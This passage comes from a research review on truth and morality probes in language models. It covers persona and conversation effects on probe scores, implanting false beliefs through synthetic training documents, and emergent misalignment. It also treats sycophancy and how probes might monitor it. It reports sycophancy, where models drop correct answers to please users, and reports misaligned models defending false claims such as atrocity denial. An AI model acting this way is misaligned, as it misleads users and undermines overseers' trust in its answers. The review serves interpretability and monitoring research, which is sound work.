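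Style could also matter. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, a reward model could learn to penalise both. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. Its political lean resembled that of the reward models on only one of the four datasets, the facts written by language models. So style may explain part of the result, though the simple model would miss subtler features such as an academic tone.

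Another explanation is that facts correlate with party positions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models lean left partly because their training data reflect an expert consensus that agrees with progressive views on various issues. A reward model that learned to favour accurate claims would then favour the left on issues where the evidence supports left-wing positions. But the truth-trained reward models showed no clear extra lean on climate change, the obvious example of such an issue. Their lean was strongest on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values. The same paper also found that models' answers were furthest left in English and often more centrist or right-leaning in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Facts do not change with the language of the question, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

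The reward models may instead have learned to give higher scores to statements typical of a certain type of author, in line with Joshi and colleagues' proposal about truthful groups of authors. If encyclopaedias and academic articles are more accurate than most text, and their writers also lean left, then training a model to score accurate statements higher could also raise its scores for other statements those writers would make. This would explain a lean on questions of value, where neither the left-leaning nor the right-leaning statement is more accurate. Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause open.

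Later work has not settled the question. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 US news articles using only the article provided, and picked out the sentences in the answers that the article did not support. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% of those in answers about articles from right-leaning sources. Because the lean appeared in unsupported statements, the result seems to count against the idea that it comes from accuracy.

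But a sentence that the article doesn't support may still be true. Wang and colleagues also classified only the unsupported sentences, so the supported ones might have looked just as left-leaning. Their classifier was only moderately accurate (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) and was trained on whole articles, not single sentences.

Neither study measured whether a truth direction in an unmodified model overlaps with a political one. Training a reward model changes its weights, so the lean that Fulay and colleagues found could have developed during that training. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used a method that could test for this overlap directly, but applied it to job status rather than politics. They gave OLMo-2 32B a set of fact-checked claims from social media posts and changed only the poster's job, for instance from line cook to accountant. This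 gave them one direction for job status and another for whether a claim was true.

In the later layers of the base model, the direction for lower status partly overlapped with the direction for "true" (cosine similarity 0.24), and steering along it made the model slightly more likely to call a claim true. After further training on example conversations, the overlap disappeared, and the same kind of steering made the model slightly more likely to call a claim false. Probes identified the poster's job almost perfectly before and after this training. The training changed how that information affected the verdict, but the effect on the model's answers was less than one percentage point.

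The same experiment with political party would show whether a model's truth direction favours one side's speakers. Testing whether it favours one side's claims would require true and false claims that appeal to each side. "Human activity is warming the climate" is true and more popular on the left, while "Nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity" is true and more popular on the right. A probe that tracks truth should score both above their opposites. A probe with a left-wing slant would do worse on the nuclear claims than on the climate ones, and the gap should shrink if researchers removed the political direction from the hidden states.

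## How truth scores on contested claims change with the model's viewpoint

Kozlowski and colleagues changed one sentence in the prompt to have Llama 3.1 8B play either a liberal or a conservative. A truth probe gave high scores to most factual claims that are popular among liberals when the model played a liberal, but low scores to most of them when it played a conservative. The probe still classified ordinary facts correctly.

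Truth scores may change with the persona either because the model's belief changes or because the probe partly tracks what the character would endorse while the belief stays the same. A changed belief should persist when challenged and affect related answers, whereas scores that track endorsement should change back as soon as the speaker does.

### The same probes under two political personas

Kozlowski and colleagues set the persona in the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. One version was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and the other asked for a conservative Republican. They trained all their probes without a system prompt and on uncontroversial material. They used the Wikipedia statements for the truth probes and 8,000 short descriptions of actions for the morality probes. The descriptions came in matched pairs, such as truthfully telling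 a supervisor that you are sick and lying about it to avoid a shift.

They built each probe in three ways to check that the results did not depend on one method. The first used logistic regression on the full hidden state, and the second used eight features from a sparse autoencoder. The third combined the hidden states of hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "factual" on one side and "incorrect" and "mistaken" on the other.

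They then applied the finished probes, without retraining, to 360 factual claims on 12 contested topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. They also tested 300 actions on 30 topics, such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. Half of the items in each set were liberal positions and half were conservative ones. For the liberal factual claims, the median truth scores were:

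| Probe | Liberal persona | No persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 86% | Well below 50% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 75% | 68% | Well below 50% |

The word-based probe's median was also well below 50% under the conservative persona. By contrast, all three probes scored the conservative claims much higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. A persona that pushed every hidden state towards "false" could not have produced this pattern.

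Many conservative claims still got low truth scores under the conservative persona. This matches the model's written answers, since it rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. The scores therefore seem to follow the positions the model takes in the role, which are not always what the researchers expected from each party.

The effect was clearer for moral questions. For actions associated with conservatives, the median score for "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

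The personas had much less effect on ordinary statements. Without a persona, the truth probes classified 94% to 99% of new facts correctly, and the morality probes classified about 99% of new actions correctly. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, although the autoencoder-based truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. Testing a probe only on everyday facts would probably miss how much personas affect its scores on contested claims.

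With no persona, the probes gave high scores to most of the liberal claims and actions, which matches the positions the model tends to take by default. For factual claims, these scores may reflect accuracy rather than bias, because the evidence supports the claims more common among liberals on climate change and the 2020 election. But accuracy can't explain why the scores change with the persona.

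Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the tests on seven other chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the logistic regression and word-based probes. The personas made almost no difference in the early layers, but gaps appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the models. The only statistically significant change in the unexpected direction came from the logistic regression truth probe on the conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B.

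The endorsement explanation is more plausible because Kozlowski and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model may already represent whether it is about to agree. A probe that detected only upcoming agreement could still classify ordinary factual claims almost perfectly.

### Which side the model associates with "good"

Political directions exist in a model's hidden states even when it has no persona. Kozlowski and colleagues studied whether a persona changes what those directions have in common with other directions. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at layer 24 for 9,493 common words and built 33 directions, each running between two opposites such as bad and good. They computed each direction as a difference of means, using ten pairs of opposing words.

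They built every direction separately under each persona and compared them by cosine similarity. The direction from "conservative" to "liberal" changed most in relation to the others:

| Compared with the direction towards | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "us" (from "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "successful" | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| "strong" | 0.37 | −0.46 |
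| "wise" | 0.39 | −0.37 |

Without a system prompt, all five similarities were between −0.03 and 0.10, so the liberal direction was roughly at right angles to the others. Its angle to "good" was about 67 degrees under the liberal persona, meaning that "liberal" leaned towards "good", and about 118 degrees under the conservative persona, meaning that "conservative" did.

Individual words moved in the same way. Under the liberal persona, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" correlated at 0.75 with its position between "bad" and "good", compared with 0.02 without a system prompt. Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79. Most other relationships between words hardly changed. For example, "lawyer" stayed close to "attorney" under both personas.

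This reorganisation resembles what a model would learn from one side's writing. Kozlowski and colleagues used word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, to train one model on about 69 million tokens of liberal text and another on the same amount of conservative text. Both sets of text came from news sites, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two word2vec models correlated with the differences between the two personas at 0.64, on average across the eight language models.

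The changed geometry also helps predict the model's behaviour. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along one direction and measured the effect on a different judgement, for example by steering towards "soft" while the model rated words as good or bad. Under the conservative persona, these side effects correlated at 0.74 with the similarities between directions measured under that persona, and at 0.57 with those measured under the liberal persona. Under the liberal persona, the correlations were 0.59 with the similarities measured under that persona and 0.44 with those measured under the conservative one.

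These results explain the moral scores better than the truth scores. If a persona moves "conservative" closer to "good", a fixed morality probe could easily rate actions associated with conservatives as more acceptable. The direction from "false" to "true" was also among the 33, but its relation to "liberal" was not one of the five that changed most in Llama 3.1 8B. A truth probe's scores could still shift if the probe partly follows a general good–bad direction, as the steering results of Lu and colleagues suggest. If removing that direction shrank the gap in truth scores between personas, approval would account for part of the gap.

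### Conversations that reverse truth scores

A model can also take on a viewpoint gradually, without an instruction to play anyone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions, added "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and applied a logistic regression probe to the hidden state of that word. They summarised the scores as a margin:

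margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If the probe scores the factual answer 3 and the other answer −1, the question adds 4 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to score the other answer above the factual one.

The first test used a prompt saying that it was "opposite day" and that the model should give the opposite of each real answer. After two examples of reversed answers, the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed. The same happened in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

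These reversals suggest that both probes had learned which answer was appropriate to give. To correct for this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples, labelled according to the facts, to the factuality probe's training data, so that the probe could no longer rely on what the model was about to say. Their later experiments all used factual questions, so it remains unclear whether an ethics probe could be corrected the same way.

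The corrected factuality probe still reversed during some conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Other models or people had written both conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues inserted them as if Gemma had taken part. Margins for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, while those for general facts stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar way:

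| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The consciousness result shows that a truth score on an unsettled question can reverse within one conversation. The reversal is difficult to describe as a move from truth to falsehood, because the labels are correct only if the model has no subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the reversal on those was an error.

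Further experiments suggest that the role the model is playing causes the scores to change. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the scores changed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was voicing. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect on the scores for questions about the story. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect, but much less than the conversations did.

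The scripted argument is the best evidence for the endorsement explanation. By the later turns, the context contained arguments from both sides, and the main change between turns was the speaker. If the score had depended on the merits of the arguments, it should have settled or drifted instead of swinging with each turn. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret their results as role-play rather than changes in belief.

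Someone who favours the belief explanation could reply that a belief held only within a conversation might also change quickly, because it depends on the hidden states and not on the model's weights. One result fits this view. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user said the model was under evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions then moved much of the way back but did not become positive. If the probe had tracked only the current speaker's opinion, the margin should have recovered fully once the speaker rejected the earlier claims.

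The opposite-day correction may also have been too narrow. Its examples showed the probe a speaker who doesn't mean what they say, but the character in the chakra conversation believes what it says. The probe could have learned to ignore insincere answers and still track the opinion of a sincere speaker who is wrong. Adding characters with sincere false beliefs to the training data would test this, as long as the test characters held different beliefs.

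Other methods had similar problems. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts. A steering direction that pushed the model towards answering "Yes" at the start pushed it towards "No" on chakra questions after the conversation about chakras, although its effect on consciousness questions stayed much the same.

The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so they may become more common as models get better at adapting to context. But the results for long conversations come from only a few examples, most of which involved unusual claims.

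### Earlier statements as evidence

Context can also change a truth score for a good reason. If someone says four children are playing in water, "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to this kind of evidence. They studied Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using school science questions and descriptions of pictures.

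For Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained on answers to science questions without any supporting statements gave answers to new questions an average score of 0.50 with no earlier statements, 0.78 after supporting statements, and 0.24 after contradicting ones. In Llama 2 13B, shifting the hidden states of the earlier statements along the truth direction changed the scores of the answers that depended on them by up to about ten percentage points. The truth direction therefore seems to play a part in how the model draws conclusions.

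Unrelated statements, which should have made no difference, also changed the probes' scores by about 90% as much as relevant ones, though not consistently in the right direction. Training the probes on examples with relevant statements reduced that figure to about 58%. Some of the change in a truth score during a conversation may therefore have nothing to do with belief or endorsement.

Schouten and colleagues also found that the chat version of OLMo was more likely than the base version to treat earlier statements as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. This tendency could help explain the chakra conversation, whose earlier turns contain repeated claims that chakras have spiritual power. It explains the scripted argument less well, because both sides' statements stayed in the context while the scores swung. It can't easily explain the political personas, since the prompt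 "Respond as an American conservative Republican" contains no evidence about voter fraud.

Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction itself can turn when a question comes before a statement. A fixed probe could then misclassify a claim even if the model's assessment of it has not changed. Adarsh and colleagues found that the direction turned more when the added context contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. For claims checked by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, the direction turned further in the later layers of three of the four models.

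Kozlowski and colleagues' probes remained accurate on ordinary facts under both personas, so the truth direction probably did not change much for those facts, though it could have changed for political claims. Retraining the probe on ordinary facts under each persona would show how much of the gap in scores between personas comes from a change in the direction.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues found that when a model plays Charles Darwin, probes mostly do not give high truth scores to things that people believed in 1882, which suggests that probes do not simply follow the speaker's opinions. They studied 15 personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, they compared false statements the persona would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, with false statements on similar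 topics that the persona would have rejected.

With only a system prompt, the model stayed in character in all of its responses to questions about its identity. For all 15 personas, the prompt also raised the scores of statements the character would have believed relative to those the character would have rejected, by an average of 0.86 on the probe's raw scale. But the scores of the two kinds of statement remained close together, and those the character would have believed did not move into the range of true statements.

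Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to detect whether the character would believe a false statement. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). The model therefore contains information about what Darwin would accept, mostly along a different direction from truth. However, Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosine similarity can hide overlap between probes, so a near-zero value is not conclusive on its own.

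Under the persona, the probe mostly continued to track something stable, probably the model's default belief, with a small contribution from the character's opinions. The persona did not change the model's belief much, and the probe did not mainly track what the character endorsed, so the results count against the simplest version of either explanation.

One possible reason the political personas had a larger effect is that Kozlowski and colleagues took the hidden state from the end of the prompt, just before the answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues took it from the end of the statement. For the directions between words, Kozlowski and colleagues found that averaging over the whole prompt roughly halved the differences between personas. If probes behave similarly, an early hidden state may mostly contain the model's assessment of the claim, while the last one also contains its upcoming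 response. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when the statement was in the model's turn instead of the user's, so who makes the statement seems to matter less.

The claims differ too. Sturgeon and colleagues excluded claims that people still debate, and scientists have long rejected the aether. Many of the political claims have large numbers of supporters, so the model's training data probably includes many texts that assert them and many that deny them. A persona may have more influence when the training data is mixed in this way. This would also explain why scores for ordinary facts barely changed under the political personas, but it does not explain the chakra result as easily.

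Model size is a less likely reason. Sturgeon and colleagues used a large model, but the reversals in Gemma 3 were stronger in the larger versions. A direct comparison would test historical errors and current political claims in the same model, with probes at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. If the political scores shifted only at the end of the prompt, the probe would probably be detecting the model's upcoming answer. If they also shifted at the end of the statement, whether people still dispute the claim would better explain the result.

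### Views that come from training

Prompts leave a model's weights unchanged, so they may be a weak way to change its beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared prompting with further training as ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to an obviously wrong law of gravity. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts per claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For training, they generated 40,000 documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

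Persuasive prompts and training on thousands of documents asserting a false claim had similar effects on the output of an ordinary truth probe. With either method, the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct alternative as false for most claims, but not for the most implausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them to answer from common sense, asking them to find errors in text that supported the claim, and having another model argue against them for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claims, whereas the trained models kept most of them. One trained model had learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one case, it mentioned the usual advice in its reasoning but still chose 450°F.

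This is strong evidence that a reversed truth score does not prove a lasting change in belief. It also shows that some prompts move truth scores much more than Sturgeon and colleagues' personas did. The persuasive prompts contained arguments for a specific claim, with supporting details that a model may treat as evidence, while the Darwin prompt only described a person and what he could have known.

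Slocum and colleagues then tried to train a stricter probe. They taught 20 false claims and 20 true ones to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not taught it. For each topic, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that topic. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The probes may also have relied on the style of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. A claim can therefore have a distinctive hidden state even if the model believes it.

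*Social Priors* applies the same kind of training to the question of why people use AI chatbots, on which people could reasonably disagree. It compares claims from four "worlds", each with a different answer: users mainly want to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own goals, or just to complete a task. Each model learned one answer from about 12,000 documents, and this training made its truth scores favour its own world.

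The models' behaviour supports the belief explanation here. The model trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where players can send money and hope to get some back, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The models also still gave different estimates of why people use chatbots after they were told that their training had contained false information. These models had no character to play, and the learned claims affected decisions that the documents had not described.

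Training a model to play a character has a less consistent effect. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest used 300 answers in a historical character's voice. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, uses a short description of the character's worldview and trains the model to prefer answers that fit it. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. They placed truth scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also checked how often the models defended false claims and used them in later reasoning:

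| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern historical misconceptions. In the last row, the truth score is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behaviour was measured on a wider range of false claims. The rows are not fully comparable, but they suggest that a model can firmly defend a character's claims even when its truth scores move only partway towards "true". After the lightest training, the model often withdrew a claim but kept the character's voice.

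Open Character Training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern facts that the character would not have accepted. This suggests a wider change in belief, because a model that only repeated the character's best-known opinions would not need to deny these facts. Lighter training had no clear effect on the truth scores of such facts.

The scores were also weakly related to whether models defended individual claims. After the lightest training, models defended about 7% of claims whose truth scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above (correlation 0.21). There would be little reason to expect this relationship if the probe tracked only the character's voice.

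### What this means for disputed moral claims

The belief tests do not require a claim to be true or false, so researchers could also apply them to moral claims such as "eating meat is wrong". Slocum and colleagues did not test moral beliefs, which they list as a limitation. The results on emergent misalignment include some moral claims, but nearly everyone agrees about them. In Llama 3.3 70B, truth scores rose by 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities, but by only 0.03 for endorsements of violence and 0.05 for general moral errors, such as the claim that torturing animals for fun is acceptable.

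The misaligned models still defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the moral ones. They may argue for cruelty while still representing it as wrong, or a probe trained on claims about cities and word meanings may miss changes in moral judgement. The high rates of defence don't show which explanation is right, because the models also defended ordinary factual errors.

Scores for disputed moral claims seem to depend more on the persona. Kozlowski and colleagues' morality probes stayed accurate on lying to a supervisor, but their scores for actions such as owning a gun changed with the model's political role. No study has yet combined these scores with tests of whether the model's new moral position persists or affects its other decisions.

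To test whether role-play changes a model's moral beliefs, researchers could have the model play a vegan activist for several turns and check whether a morality probe's score for "eating meat is wrong" rises. They would then end the role-play and ask the model to plan a conference dinner, without mentioning animals in the request. If the score fell back and the menus were the same as in a new conversation, the probe was probably tracking the activist's endorsement. If the menus contained less meat and the model defended the moral claim as a plain assistant, a change in belief would be more likely. Because the earlier talk about animals could itself influence the menus, the researchers would also need to run a conversation in which the model wrote a story about a vegan activist instead of playing one, and compare the results.

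## Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

A language model can also change its position without playing a character, just because a user states an opinion. A model that stops naming Canberra as the capital of Australia because a user insists it is Sydney has dropped a correct answer. If the user instead insists that eating meat is wrong, and the model goes from describing both sides to agreeing, it has left a neutral stance, but no reference source can settle whether its new answer is worse.

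*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer, from opinion sycophancy, where it leaves a neutral stance to agree with the user. In one of the two models studied, the two behaviours have almost the same direction in the hidden states, but in the other they don't. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly fail to detect even factual sycophancy.

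### Scoring agreement with and without a right answer

Factual sycophancy is easy to score. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a user's opinion and count how often the opinion changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this with mathematical and medical questions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also has users state correct opinions, to count valid corrections separately from errors.

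Opinion questions have no known answer, so benchmarks often just count how often the model's answer matches the user's. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses this measure on several sets of questions, including 300 from a political quiz, of which 159 are asked by liberal users and 141 by conservative users. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match the user about 53% of the time and count as sycophantic in those cases, even though it never changed its position.

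Testing both sides of a topic avoids this mistake. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama 3 8B in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. The model usually agreed with both. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but rejected the opposite view about as often, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. Buchan scores each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. On 7 of 25 topics, both rates were above 60%. The prompt asked the model to talk like a friend and not give a balanced analysis, which probably encouraged it to agree.

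*SWAY* (2026) similarly measures how far a model's agreement shifts between prompts that push in opposite directions. Neither method needs a correct answer. But a shift isn't always a fault, because a user may offer a good argument. *Pander Score* (2026) therefore counts a model's support for a factual claim as sycophantic only if it follows the user's apparent view more closely than any new evidence justifies.

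### Do the two kinds share a direction?

Baez and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 short conversations about facts and 3,000 about opinions. In the factual ones, the user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion ones, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant responds with a more neutral view. In both, the user then pushes back with a phrase like "No, that's not true." Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled whether they had given in to the user.

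Excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave in more often on facts (74.0%) than on opinions (25.9%), while Llama gave in more often on opinions (44.0%) than on facts (33.6%).

For each model and kind of sycophancy, Baez and colleagues selected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of these conversations, with these AUROCs:

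| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy works almost as well on the other. In Llama, such a probe loses much of its accuracy on the other kind, although a probe trained on a mixture of both reaches 0.92 on each.

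Steering gave a similar result. The difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either direction could change the rate of either kind of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19. Using separate directions in Llama also reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

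The probe results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only the words of the replies reached AUROCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma tends to give in with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", so its shared direction may partly represent apologising. Baez and colleagues don't report how well the word-based classifier transfers from facts to opinions. If it transferred well in Gemma and badly in Llama, wording could explain much of the difference between the models.

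The conversations also don't fully fit the definitions. GPT-5-mini wrote the first corrections, so some of the facts the models gave up may have been outside their knowledge. In some opinion conversations, the first reply argues against the user. For example, when a user complains that mathematics rarely applies to everyday problems, the assistant defends its practical value. If the model then agrees with the user, it has moved from disagreement rather than from a neutral stance.

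Sycophancy may divide further by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Google's Gemma 2 to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier that used only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while probes on the hidden states from layer 14 onwards separated the three motives perfectly. This separation was easier because the prompts differed, but probes were still 96.7% accurate when the pressure to agree came only from the situation and the prompt assigned no personality.

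### Factual probes and sycophantic answers

Baez and colleagues trained their probes on examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained only on ordinary facts mostly can't detect sycophancy, which makes them less useful.

Ying and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, who favoured a particular option. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident or correct. For each switch, they made a control with the same question and biography, except that the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both versions, so a probe can't distinguish them just by detecting agreement.

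Probes trained on the FLEED statements, which cover five kinds of truth, had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these pairs, close to chance. Adding sycophantic answers to the training data fixed this, so the hidden states contain the relevant information.

The questions' difficulty could account for part of the failure, since factual probes often transfer badly to harder tasks. But Ying and colleagues also found a difference between base and chat models, which difficulty does not explain as easily. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, factual probes reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.59 and 0.62. (These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, which may be why the scores are above 0.55.)

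Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training of chat models moves their representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for this shift is better for Llama than for Qwen 2.5, where the shift appeared only with the stronger penalty. The comparison doesn't show that the shift causes sycophancy, since the same training changes many other things.

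In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about factual sycophancy. Pandey gave models prompts in which a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", then compared the hidden states for wrong and right answers. Probes trained on this contrast could also separate true from false statements, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Training two models further against sycophancy reduced it by 93% and 46% but hardly changed how well the probes transferred.

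The two studies probably measure different things. Pandey probes the end of the user's prompt, where the model may represent that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues probe the model's answer. A model could represent the user's mistake and then write an answer that a factual probe can't distinguish from an honest one. If so, a monitor for factual sycophancy should score the user's claim as well as the reply.

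Pandey also studied agreement with opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." Many of the same attention heads were important for factual sycophancy, false statements and opinions. But the opinion direction was nearly orthogonal to the factual sycophancy direction, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between factual sycophancy and false statements. This appears to support the separation that Baez and colleagues found in Llama, though the two directions could differ solely because Pandey computed the factual one by contrasting wrong with right claims and the opinion one by contrasting agreement with disagreement. Switching off the shared heads had small and inconsistent effects on opinions, making Gemma 2 2B slightly more likely to agree and Llama 3.3 70B slightly less.

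### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point inside a model where the user's opinion starts to determine its answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong answer. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. This figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so the user's opinion did not replace a correct answer in every case. A user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model, while "I believe" produced 13.6 points more agreement than "they believe".

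They tracked the answer through Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the early layers, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. When the prompt contained no opinion, it began to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model increasingly favoured the user's answer, which dominated from about layer 19, and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

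Wang and colleagues also copied hidden states between prompts with and without an opinion, which reduced or induced sycophancy. But in Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the change began.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located an earlier stage. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion, even after they had swapped the options' labels, and incorrectly after a user stated a wrong answer. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the prompt without an opinion into the prompt with one, a layer at a time. Let Δ be the model's preference for the correct answer over the user's. The share of the original preference that copying restores is

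(Δ_copied − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after copying, copying has restored half of the preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this share began to rise at about layer 12, so the opinion was already affecting the last token at that layer. The model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. Chen and colleagues showed this with a third prompt that had no opinion but swapped the labels of two options. Copying into that prompt had almost no effect before layer 17.

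A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described an answer without naming it, for instance by writing "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen". In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

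Here the user's opinion seems to redirect the retrieval itself. "Override" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the model retrieves the correct answer and then replaces it. Probes on the later heads found the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did. This may help explain why factual probes miss sycophantic answers, since there may be little trace of the correct answer where the model produces its reply.

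Pushback without an alternative answer works differently. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same as before. Several of the new ones still encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. A monitor may have a better chance of finding the correct answer in this case.

All these experiments used factual questions. A question of opinion may have no correct answer to redirect or suppress, but the heads that carry the user's view could still contribute to sycophancy, because they represent what the user said and not whether it is right. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same heads carry users' preferences in more open-ended conversations.

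### Are models less selective about morals?

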